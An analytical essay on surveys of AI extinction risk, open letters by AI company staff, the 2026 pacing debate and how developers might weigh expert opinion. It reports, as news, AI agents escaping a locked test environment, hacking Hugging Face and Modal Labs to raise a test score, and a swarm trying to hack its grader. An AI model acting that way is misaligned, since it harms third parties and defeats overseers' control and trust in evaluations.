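Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from researchers. One concerned funding, because Open Philanthropy, which promotes effective altruism, paid for the survey, and AI Impacts has had other backers from the same movement. Katja Grace replied that such criticism is hard to answer, that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs are more varied than people assume. Open Philanthropy also funded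 the 2023 collaboration, in which half of the participants ended with an estimate of 0.12%, so its funding doesn't guarantee high estimates, though it may well influence which questions get asked.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He objected that some of them told people to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at everything, so almost any answer could support an alarming conclusion. He is right about the question on long-run outcomes, but it produced the lowest mean of the four, and the three about extinction didn't include the assumption. Tim van Erven, who took part and regretted it, complained that the survey never said how AI would cause extinction. But one version of the question named loss of human control as the cause, and people gave higher answers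 to it than to the version that left the cause open.

Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the conferences on AI and ethics. This is a fair complaint, and the survey can't show how those researchers would have answered. Grace's general defence was that at least one survey should ask researchers about extinction, though surveys should ask them about other things too. That seems reasonable now that the UCL team has asked its open question about worries.

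Dietterich also doubted that most respondents had carried out a careful risk analysis, and this objection is harder to answer. Some of the survey answers support it. Respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but an even chance of being able to take over every *occupation* only by 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so one would expect the two dates to be close. Grace and colleagues treat this kind of inconsistency as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts.

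In a study related to the tournament, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked. The estimates were far lower when people first saw the odds of some very unlikely events. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute thought that specialists and superforecasters would be swayed less, because they are used to probabilities or had settled views. That is plausible, but a reader of the announcement pointed out that even a much smaller effect could change the specialists' estimates enormously.

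### Do sceptics just not know the arguments?

Severin Field emailed 1,090 people in machine learning and AI safety for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, and 111 replied. He asked how well they knew certain AI safety ideas and whether they agreed with nine statements about AI. He found two clusters of belief: one group saw AI as a tool that its owners can always switch off, while the other expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation.

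Respondents who knew AI safety concepts were more likely to be worried. One such concept is instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. About 63% of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. Another is scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents familiar with it, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

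Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. The same numbers would appear if people worried first and learned about the research afterwards. Someone who already fears AI will read about AI safety and learn its vocabulary, just as people who can explain a rising sign are more likely than others to believe in astrology. AI Impacts had the same problem. Respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9% for extinction, against 5% for those who had thought little, and Grace and colleagues couldn't tell whether thinking had caused the worry or the reverse.

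Field's survey gives no better support to the opposite argument a sceptic might make, that safety researchers may worry because they don't know how the systems work. The safety researchers in the survey did know less than the others about some standard machine-learning concepts, but they made up 9% of the sample, which is ten people at most, and many had come through the same fellowship programme as Field.

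The correlations are weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in the answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05).

Field also ran a small experiment, which is better suited to separating cause from effect. He gave each person one of four texts at random. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions barely moved, whichever text people read. The experiment could have missed a modest effect, because the excerpts were short and only 87 people got past this stage. But while ignorance may explain some researchers' lack of concern, it doesn't explain the views of the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration. They spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, learned to summarise the case for worry and finished with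 an estimate of 0.12%.

### What averaging does to the numbers

Anyone who reports "what experts think" has to combine many answers into one, and the method can matter as much as the choice of experts. For example, five estimates of 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50% have a median of 5% and a mean of 13.2%, while the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of about 3.5%.

To calculate it, convert each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), so that 50% becomes 1 and 0.1% becomes about 0.001. Multiply the five odds together and take the fifth root, which is 0.0358. Converting back gives 0.0358/1.0358, or 3.5%. The three methods react very differently when one person changes an answer:

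| Method | Original five | 50% becomes 90% | 0.1% becomes 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean | 13.2% | 21.2% | 13.2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.5% | 5.3% | 0.9% |

The mean is the right choice for someone who believes that one of the five people has the correct probability but who has no idea which. It gives the most worried person great influence, since the answer of 50% contributes 10 of the mean's 13.2 percentage points. The mean barely changes if the least worried person says one in a million instead of one in a thousand.

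The median is a sensible choice if the extreme answers are mostly careless or meant for effect, but it would be a mistake if the person who said 50% had seen something the others had missed.

The geometric mean of odds assumes that an expert is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, measured in odds. Its advantage is that if all five people learn something that doubles their odds, the combined odds double too, whereas the odds implied by the mean would rise only by a factor of 1.57. But it is very sensitive to tiny probabilities, and few people can tell whether they mean one in a thousand or one in a million. A single answer of zero makes the result zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that seven of 163 participants, six of them superforecasters, had given AI extinction a probability of exactly zero.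 The analysis left them out, which avoids a result of zero but removes the least worried people.

Combining forecasts improves accuracy on questions whose answers are now known. In the 2022 tournament, the median of all forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. This happens because some people guess too high and others too low, and their errors partly cancel. On the four AI questions, however, both groups tended to guess too low, so averaging their forecasts also gives a number that is too low. If experts share a mistake about extinction, in either direction, all three methods will preserve it.

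## What does a signed open statement show?

Open statements about AI differ widely in what they ask for, which affects who signs them. Four texts since 2023 bear directly on whether developers should hold back. The Future of Life Institute published the pause letter of March 2023 and the superintelligence statement of October 2025. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement about extinction. *Pacing the Frontier*, from July 2026, came from employees of AI companies.

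| Statement | Request | Prominent signers | Prominent absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Treat extinction from AI as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war | Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Yann LeCun, then at Meta |
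| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Ban the development of superintelligence until two conditions hold | Hinton, Bengio, public figures from outside AI | Heads of the leading AI companies |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | US support for an international effort to build tools for pacing | Dario Amodei, chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI | Musk's AI company |

Company heads signed open statements that restricted nothing, but not ones that would have stopped their work. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, an overview of these statements, draws the same contrast between the two 2023 statements. Musk is the only company leader it names among the pause letter's supporters.

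A missing signature can be weak evidence of what someone believes. Amodei didn't sign the pause letter in March 2023, but his absence didn't mean he thought AI was safe, since he signed the sentence about extinction two months later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains that a pause made little sense in 2023 because developers would have had no good use for the time. He compares studying alignment on the weak models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

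The October 2025 statement is the only one of the four that gives opinion a formal role. Its ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence would be developed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". An expert survey could measure the first condition and a poll the second, but the statement sets no threshold for either. On current evidence, neither condition is close to being met. About half of the researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and 64% of Americans in the Future of Life Institute's own poll wanted no superhuman AI, at least until it is proven safe. If opinion became more favourable, a developer could probably word a poll question to show "buy-in", and a critic could word one to show the lack of it.

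### What a name on the list can show

*Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous, on the day it appeared, 28 July 2026, according to a copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026). Willison (2026) noted 1,324 signers by 2 August, but nobody counted the people who read the statement and declined to sign it.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz quotes an estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed as of the first evening, or about 4% of the three together, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. The other 96% include people who disagreed, feared for their careers or hadn't yet heard of the letter. Mowshowitz thinks a far higher share of the biggest names signed, which seems right given the list, but this may be partly because organisers approached them first.

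A signed statement can be easier to interpret when nearly everyone in a group signs it. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board brought back Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed. Because so many had signed, the board could be fairly sure what the staff would do. However, colleagues may have pressed one another to sign, and many employees had a financial stake in the outcome.

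A missing signature is also easier to interpret if the non-signer explains it. Willison describes an open letter on AI models with downloadable weights, published shortly before *Pacing the Frontier*, that Anthropic didn't sign. Three days later the company set out its own position, including its fear that authoritarian governments would build more powerful models than American ones.

A short statement can hide large disagreements among its signers. Seventy signers of *Pacing the Frontier* left public comments on it. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that survival depends on coordinating to slow the race, and an operations manager at Anthropic called the industry's course "insane and suicidal". But Jeremy Hadfield, also at Anthropic, didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet and wanted only the option to slow down. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing could do more harm than good, but signed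 because a planned attempt would be better than one improvised in a crisis. One Anthropic employee took slowing down to mean devoting a larger share of research and development to safety, without reducing the total.

Mowshowitz thinks the vagueness was deliberate, and he defends it because a text that said "stop" would have lost many signatures. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, objected to the phrase "emerging risks". He suspected that the public would take it to mean models that break out of their test environments, while some signers meant the end of humanity. Both are probably right, since vague wording attracts more signatures but makes each one less informative.

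The signatures on the pause letter were also a poor guide to how many experts expected extinction, or even how many expected a pause. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, interviewed some of its early signatories for *Why They're Worried* (2023). Relatively few saw AI as a looming threat to humanity itself. Many were more concerned about the speed of competition between companies, and many didn't expect the six-month pause to happen.

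Signers can also see who signed before them. If ten people reach a view on their own and ninety more sign because they trust the ten, the hundred names are about as much evidence as the first ten. The July list opened with chief scientists, and Amodei's name was near the top. Anthropic employees made up 533 of the 1,134 signers, although OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have nearly twice as many staff as Anthropic. People who worry about AI may be more likely to work at Anthropic. But employees also take little risk by signing when their chief executive has signed and their company supports the text.

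That risk matters because a signature is better evidence when the signer has something to lose. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a danger is serious, and a researcher who is well placed to know signs a warning. If he would sign 80% of the time when the danger is serious and 60% of the time when it isn't, because signing looks good, his signature raises the observer's estimate only to 25%. If he could lose his job for signing, he might sign 8% of the time when the danger is serious and 1% of the time when it isn't. His signature would then be less likely, but it would raise the estimate to 67%.

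By this standard, a signature from Musk's company would have been more informative in July than another from Anthropic. Musk's own signature in March 2023 was a poor guide to his conduct, since he founded xAI, a competitor to OpenAI, the same year. Jacob Coxon signed in July, as did hundreds of his colleagues at Anthropic. In September he gave up his career in the industry, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, which is much stronger evidence than his signature that he meant what he said. It is still one person's judgement, and he could be sincere but mistaken.

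### From a petition to a delay

The petition followed a security failure that OpenAI revealed on 21 July. Its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said it was the first breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He later said developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt.

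*Pacing the Frontier* came out a week later. Its signers wanted tools for pacing automated AI research, which AI systems largely carry out themselves. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described these as tools to slow development if it ever became necessary. The signers didn't ask any company to slow down immediately. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies, though OpenAI added that the need for pacing would come "at some point in the future".

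By early September, some industry leaders wanted more. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until companies shared safety standards. Coxon resigned a few days later.

Amodei published his first essay on pacing on Saturday 12 September. Berkowitz (2026) gives the times of the essay and the responses in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. The essay appeared at 10 a.m. New York time. About an hour later, Musk quoted it and wrote "Dario is right". At 12.30 p.m. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". In an interview released that day, he also ruled out a stock market listing for OpenAI that year because the company had too much safety work to do. At 7 p.m.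 Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed working through. Berkowitz adds that Musk had "pointedly not joined" earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but Musk had signed the pause letter.

Amodei asked for more than the July petition had. He wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, and proposed three steps:

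1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

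Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

The other executives had endorsed slowing AI progress without committing to a particular pace. Altman said progress would stay rapid but should be slower than it could be. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports, however, that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, pushed back against a coordinated slowdown, although Meta's chief scientist had signed the July petition. The 62 Meta employees on the first day's list could not speak for Zuckerberg, so a developer that wanted to know what Meta would do needed to hear from him.

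Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), followed on 30 November. It proposes a law built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. Amodei also announced the six-week delay in training Anthropic's next model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei's proposed law would start with a wait of 60 to 90 days.

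### Did the delay achieve anything?

Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay for a company in a close race. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and campaigns for a slowdown, thinks it will achieve little. Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that, in the project's model, the training delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is so small in the model because Anthropic's research continues while the training run is on hold. Lifland expects a 14-day wait after every advance to do more. If Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid improvement, he expects it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

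These judgements are compatible, because Amodei was assessing what Anthropic might lose to its rivals and Lifland was assessing how much time the world would gain. The loss matters for judging a company's sincerity, but the gain matters more for judging a safety measure, because a company can make a real sacrifice that helps hardly anyone. Lifland's figures are better for comparing the two measures than for predicting dates, because they depend on a model of how AI speeds up its own development, which forecasters know little about.

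Some readers doubted that the pause involved any sacrifice. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one asked whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake delay announced so publicly. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety, which is harder to explain as part of a normal schedule. Embedded evaluators could settle the question if Anthropic let them see its original plans and publish what they found.

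A deeper disagreement is about whether pacing is enough. Amodei rejects a pause partly because of authoritarian states, and partly because he expects great benefits from AI and believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland and his colleagues think making the risk very small would take many years. Since the US lead over China is much shorter than that, they want an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international deal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accuses Amodei of asserting, without argument, that careful work can make the risk acceptable.

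All of them support a slower pace and might sign the same one-sentence statement in favour of it, but they disagree about whether Anthropic should be training its next model in January.

### What changed Amodei's mind?

Amodei writes in the first essay that two things convinced him. One was that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI systems had become better at helping build their successors. The other was the attack on Hugging Face. He describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets nobody had assigned them, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded their performance. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's machinery and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also acknowledged similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic.

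Neither reason is a poll or an expert survey, and neither is his stated reason for the training delay, better security and alignment. The second essay's opening argument is based on the speed of AI progress and the choices developers make, and it cites no survey of public or expert opinion. So the clearest recent case of a developer holding back is, by its leader's own account, a response to what he saw in AI systems.

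In his writing, Amodei treats the public as entitled to a say about AI rather than as a source of evidence about its danger. He called public concern about AI justified in a June essay and described openness about risks as democratic accountability at work, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In September he wrote that society must have a say in how people use the technology and that pacing would leave more time for public deliberation.

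His account may be incomplete. By the time he published the first essay, he and more than 500 of his employees had signed the July petition, Coxon's accusations had reached a huge audience, and members of Congress were asking to stay in session to deal with AI. All of this could have influenced him even if he sincerely believed that two technical developments had convinced him. The essays show which reasons he was willing to defend in public, but not whether he would have published in September without the pressure.

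### Are the companies asking for rules that suit them?

David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, answered the executives on the night of 12 September. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know it was an election-season trick or "just another bid for regulatory capture", in which companies shape rules for their own benefit.

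The suspicion is reasonable. Audits and licensed testing cost a large company a small part of its budget and could keep a new competitor out of the market. Berkowitz suggests another motive, that endorsing caution may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Senator Bernie Sanders was already pushing to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal, which would restrict companies much more than embedded evaluators would. A reputation for safety also helps Anthropic's business. Quartz read Amodei's earlier warning, in January, as partly a "positioning statement". Amodei himself says that many recruits joined because of the company's responsible practices, and that customers sometimes respond similarly.

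Some of Amodei's requests are harder to explain as self-interest. A company that wanted comfortable rules would probably ask for a weak federal law that overrode stricter state laws and protected it from lawsuits. Amodei argues that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and that companies that comply should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz, who is otherwise critical of the essay, strongly agrees with him on both points.

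Anthropic has also partly met Sacks's challenge by taking on embedded evaluators and delaying a training run before any law required it to. But it has sacrificed little so far. Its voluntary wait, for example, is much shorter than the one the law would impose on everyone. This difference is consistent with the charge that Anthropic wants regulators to restrain its rivals, and also with the argument Amodei makes openly, that a company can't slow down much while its rivals don't. An outsider therefore can't infer Anthropic's motive from its behaviour.

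Even a selfish motive wouldn't make the warning false. If a manufacturer of fire doors campaigns for stricter building codes, he stands to profit, but the buildings may still be unsafe. His interest makes his testimony weaker evidence because he would probably say the same thing about a safe building, so an inspector has to look at the doors. Similarly, outsiders can put little weight on Amodei's opinion of the Hugging Face attack and read METR's investigation of it instead.

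### What rivals learn from one another's signatures

A statement can affect a developer's decision without being good evidence about the risk. Two companies may each be willing to slow down if the other does, but still race because neither is sure the other will. Suppose one of them learns from a confidential survey that its rival's leaders would like to slow down. The rival doesn't know that the first company has learned this, so it still expects the first company to race and prepares to do the same. The first company can predict that, so it races too.

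A public statement can break this deadlock by creating common knowledge, which exists when everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Each signer can see the other names and knows that the other signers can see theirs. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave common knowledge as his reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people at different companies, and in both China and the US, see that the others also want to slow down.

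Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to slow down or race. Each values the outcome at 3 if both slow down, 0 if it slows down alone, and 2 if it races, whatever the other does. If a company thinks the other will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 3*p* on average, which beats racing only if *p* is above two-thirds. Two companies that each put *p* at 50% will both race, although both would prefer that they both slow down. If public statements raise *p* to 80% for both, both will slow down.

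But suppose that racing while the other slows down is worth 4, because the winner takes the market. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other company does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is how Axios described the companies' position in July. Knowing a rival's intentions doesn't help here, and only a law or some other penalty would. Executives who really believe that a race could end in catastrophe should see themselves in the first situation, because winning such a race would be worth little to them, though their investors may see the second.

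Company employees had already used a statement in this way in February 2026, when the US Department of War was pressing AI companies to drop limits on the military use of their models. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter saying that officials were trying to divide the companies by making each one fear that the others would give in. They wrote that this tactic works only "if none of us know where the others stand". TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes them as wanting to create "shared understanding".

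Polls can't show a developer which rivals to expect restraint from. Every developer can read a published poll and knows that the others can too, but the people polled have no model to hold back. An anonymous survey of AI company staff would cover more relevant people, but rivals couldn't tell whether anyone with the power to delay a model had answered, and nobody would have to stand by their answer later. The same limitation applies to the 267 anonymous signers of *Pacing the Frontier*, who add to the total but don't show rivals who might hold back.

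Companies also have a legal reason to speak in public. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warns that US antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause because it restricts agreements between competitors. A chief executive who publishes an essay and sees others endorse it has not made such an agreement, but he has learned something about what they might do. Altman has said that OpenAI doesn't need an antitrust exemption before it works on safety.

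The developers still learned only a limited amount in 2026. In July it became common knowledge that senior people at several companies wanted tools for a slowdown, which doesn't mean that any of them would use the tools. After 12 September, everyone also knew that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk's company, along with the chair of Google DeepMind, said they favoured a slower pace. Zuckerberg's refusal was just as public, so the others now had to expect that Meta might not join them. No Chinese company had made a comparable statement. How much a developer should change its own decision because it expects a rival to hold back is a separate question, but the developer needs more than a friendly post to rely on. A rival can't see inside Anthropic but may believe an outsider who can, which is why Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to slow down.

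## How far should outside opinion move a developer's own estimate of the risk?

Suppose a developer's leaders put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 1%. They then learn that the median AI researcher in the 2023 AI Impacts survey said 5%. Before they decide what to do about their next model, they have to decide whether the survey is a reason to raise their own estimate.

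### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers have mostly studied a simpler case, in which two people with the same evidence and equal ability, called epistemic peers, reach different answers. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 per person and the other gets $45. In past disagreements, each has been right about half the time, so Christensen argues that both should treat the two answers as about equally likely. He holds that people should explain a disagreement without relying on the reasoning in dispute. The first friend therefore can't reason that the answer is $43 and so the other must have made a mistake, because the other could make the same argument for $45.

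Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, reaches a similar conclusion by imagining two equally good judges who each say which horse won in a series of races, and who never learn the results. If one of them could be 70% confident of her own verdict whenever they disagreed, then after enough races she could conclude that she was the better judge merely by comparing her answers with his. That would be absurd, so Elga thinks she should give his verdict the same weight as her own (the "equal weight view"). Elga extends this view to people who are not peers. Before working through a question, one should judge who would more probably be right if the two disagreed, and then keep to that judgment if they do.

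A developer that follows Elga would judge how reliable a group of researchers is before looking at their estimate of the risk. If they then put the risk at 5%, the developer couldn't treat them as less reliable because of that figure.

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, rejects the equal weight view. He thinks the same evidence can support slightly different levels of confidence, so two reasonable people needn't always converge. He also objects that splitting the difference ignores what the evidence supports. If one person has read the evidence well and the other badly, he thinks the right response depends on the evidence as well as the two opinions. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that philosophers disagree about the equal weight view itself, so anyone who accepts it should become less confident in it. Christensen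 admitted in an interview with *3:16 AM* that he is probably a bit more confident in his position than it allows.

Kelly's view gives a developer less freedom to discount outside opinion than it might seem to. A company that has misread the evidence will feel just as sure as one that has read it correctly. And because the evidence about extinction is so thin, other people's opinions should make up a larger part of the total evidence than they would in a dispute over a restaurant bill.

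### Which experts deserve the most weight?

A developer and the researchers in a survey are not obviously peers, so it needs some way to rate them. Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, lists five kinds of evidence that an outsider can use when experts disagree:

- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other
- how many other experts agree
- credentials and other experts' assessments
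- interests and biases
- past record

Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be the best guide to whether to trust them. Only a specialist can predict a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to check the prediction. Nobody has a record of predicting extinctions, so a developer has to rely on experts' records of forecasting other things and on Goldman's other tests.

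| Group | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Technical knowledge; many employers and countries | Only about one in ten had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines; their forecasts for tasks and occupations didn't fit together |
| Safety specialists | Know the arguments about loss of control; were closer than superforecasters on recent AI progress | Many belong to the same social circle; people who already worry are more likely to enter the field |
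| Superforecasters | Proven record on short-range questions; usually no career in AI at stake | Badly underestimated recent AI progress; most are not AI specialists |
| The developer's own staff | See unreleased models and test results | Their pay and shares may depend on going ahead; they chose to work there |

Credentials are a weaker guide on AI risk than in most fields. In the survey for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a third of the AI experts had never heard of the alignment problem (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) or knew only its name. Someone can be excellent at training models without having studied how those models might escape control.

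Comparing the arguments doesn't settle the matter either. Goldman suggests that an outsider who can't follow the technical points can still notice when one side keeps answering objections and the other doesn't. But that test wouldn't have favoured either side in the eight-week collaboration of 2023, where each could summarise the other's case well.

No group of experts does best on every test. A developer that picks its experts after seeing their estimates will be tempted to choose the group whose estimates are closest to its own.

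### Why a thousand opinions may be worth ten

Goldman also asks whether an opinion deserves more weight when more people hold it. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, a thousand of them add no evidence beyond his own opinion. The same holds for followers who copy him only some of the time, if they are as likely to copy him when he is wrong as when he is right. A second opinion adds evidence only if the second person had some chance of noticing that the first was wrong.

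The usual argument for trusting the opinion of a large group comes from a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* sets out its conditions. A group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If the voters' errors are independent and each voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, then the majority's chance of being right rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty. A majority of 101 voters is right about 98% of the time if each voter is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

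Condorcet's jury theorem does little to support relying on surveys about extinction, because it applies to yes-or-no votes and these surveys ask for a probability. In a vote on whether AI will cause extinction, a researcher who thinks the risk is 5% and one who thinks it is 0.1% would both vote no, so the vote couldn't help a developer choose between those figures. The theorem also assumes that each voter is more likely than not to be right, and nobody has shown that this holds for events of this kind.

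Independence fails too, because voters who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake if the same witness misleads them all, and AI researchers share sources much as developers do. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence assumption "notoriously violated". They prove a more modest theorem, in which large crowds do better than small groups but remain fallible. Roughly, if the evidence everyone shares is misleading one time in five, even a huge majority will be wrong one time in five.

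A formula shows how much shared error costs. Suppose that *n* people each make an estimate, that their errors all have the same variance σ², and that the errors of any two people have a correlation of *r*. The variance of their average is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *m* independent estimates would have a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions that the group is worth:

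*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

*A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (Kahn, 2012) derives the same expression for a group of equally good experts. As the group grows, its worth approaches a ceiling of 1/*r*.

| Correlation between errors | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
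| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

If the correlation between experts' errors is only 0.1, a thousand opinions are about as informative as ten independent ones, and the 2,778 responses to the AI Impacts survey would be hardly more informative. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) explains that averaging reduces the errors specific to each expert but not the error they share. A larger survey still gives a more precise picture of what researchers think, but not a much better estimate of the risk.

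Nobody knows how correlated the errors in extinction estimates are, because measuring that would require knowing the right answer. The correlation may also rise over time, since a researcher who has read that her colleagues estimate 5% may give the same figure. According to *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014), people's predictions become more correlated when they can see one another's, and the group can become less accurate.

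Consulting a different kind of expert can help more than consulting more of the same kind. Suppose errors have a correlation of 0.1 among safety specialists and among superforecasters, but are unrelated between the two groups. Ten of each would be worth 10.5 independent opinions, slightly more than a thousand specialists alone. In practice, the two groups' errors are probably somewhat correlated, and one group may be more accurate than the other.

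### From 1% to what?

The developer can combine its 1% with the researchers' 5% by averaging the log-odds, the method behind the geometric mean used earlier to combine experts' estimates. The odds are 1 to 99 for 1% and 1 to 19 for 5%. With equal weights, the developer multiplies 99 by 19 and takes the square root, which gives odds of 1 to 43.4, or about 2.25%. With a quarter of the weight on the researchers' estimate, the result is 1.5%.

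If the developer's errors are unrelated to the researchers', each side's weight should be proportional to the number of independent opinions it is worth. In the last column, the researchers together are assumed to be worth ten independent opinions.

| Weight on the researchers | Developer's new estimate | How many independent researchers the developer's judgement must be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.5% | 30 |
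| 50% | 2.25% | 10 |
| 75% | 3.4% | About 3 |
| 91% | 4.3% | 1 |

Giving the survey and the company's own estimate equal weight treats the company's judgement as equal to that of ten independent researchers, so it is less humble than it may sound. Giving the survey only a quarter of the weight treats the company's judgement as equal to that of thirty. Either weighting would be easier to justify if the researchers' errors were correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, the ten researchers would be worth about two independent opinions, and a quarter weight would require the company's judgement to be worth about six.

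A developer's choice of experts can matter more than the weights it gives them. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters. The average of the two in log-odds is 1.07%. A developer whose own estimate for the same event was 1% would barely change it if it gave both groups equal weight, but would raise it if it listened only to the specialists and lower it if it listened only to the superforecasters.

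Averaging also assumes that the two sides mostly share their evidence. In one of Kahn's examples, two equally good experts who start from even odds put an event at 70% and 80%. If their errors are almost the same, the best combined estimate is 76%. If their errors are independent, it is 88%, higher than either expert's figure, because each has found separate reasons to think the event likely.

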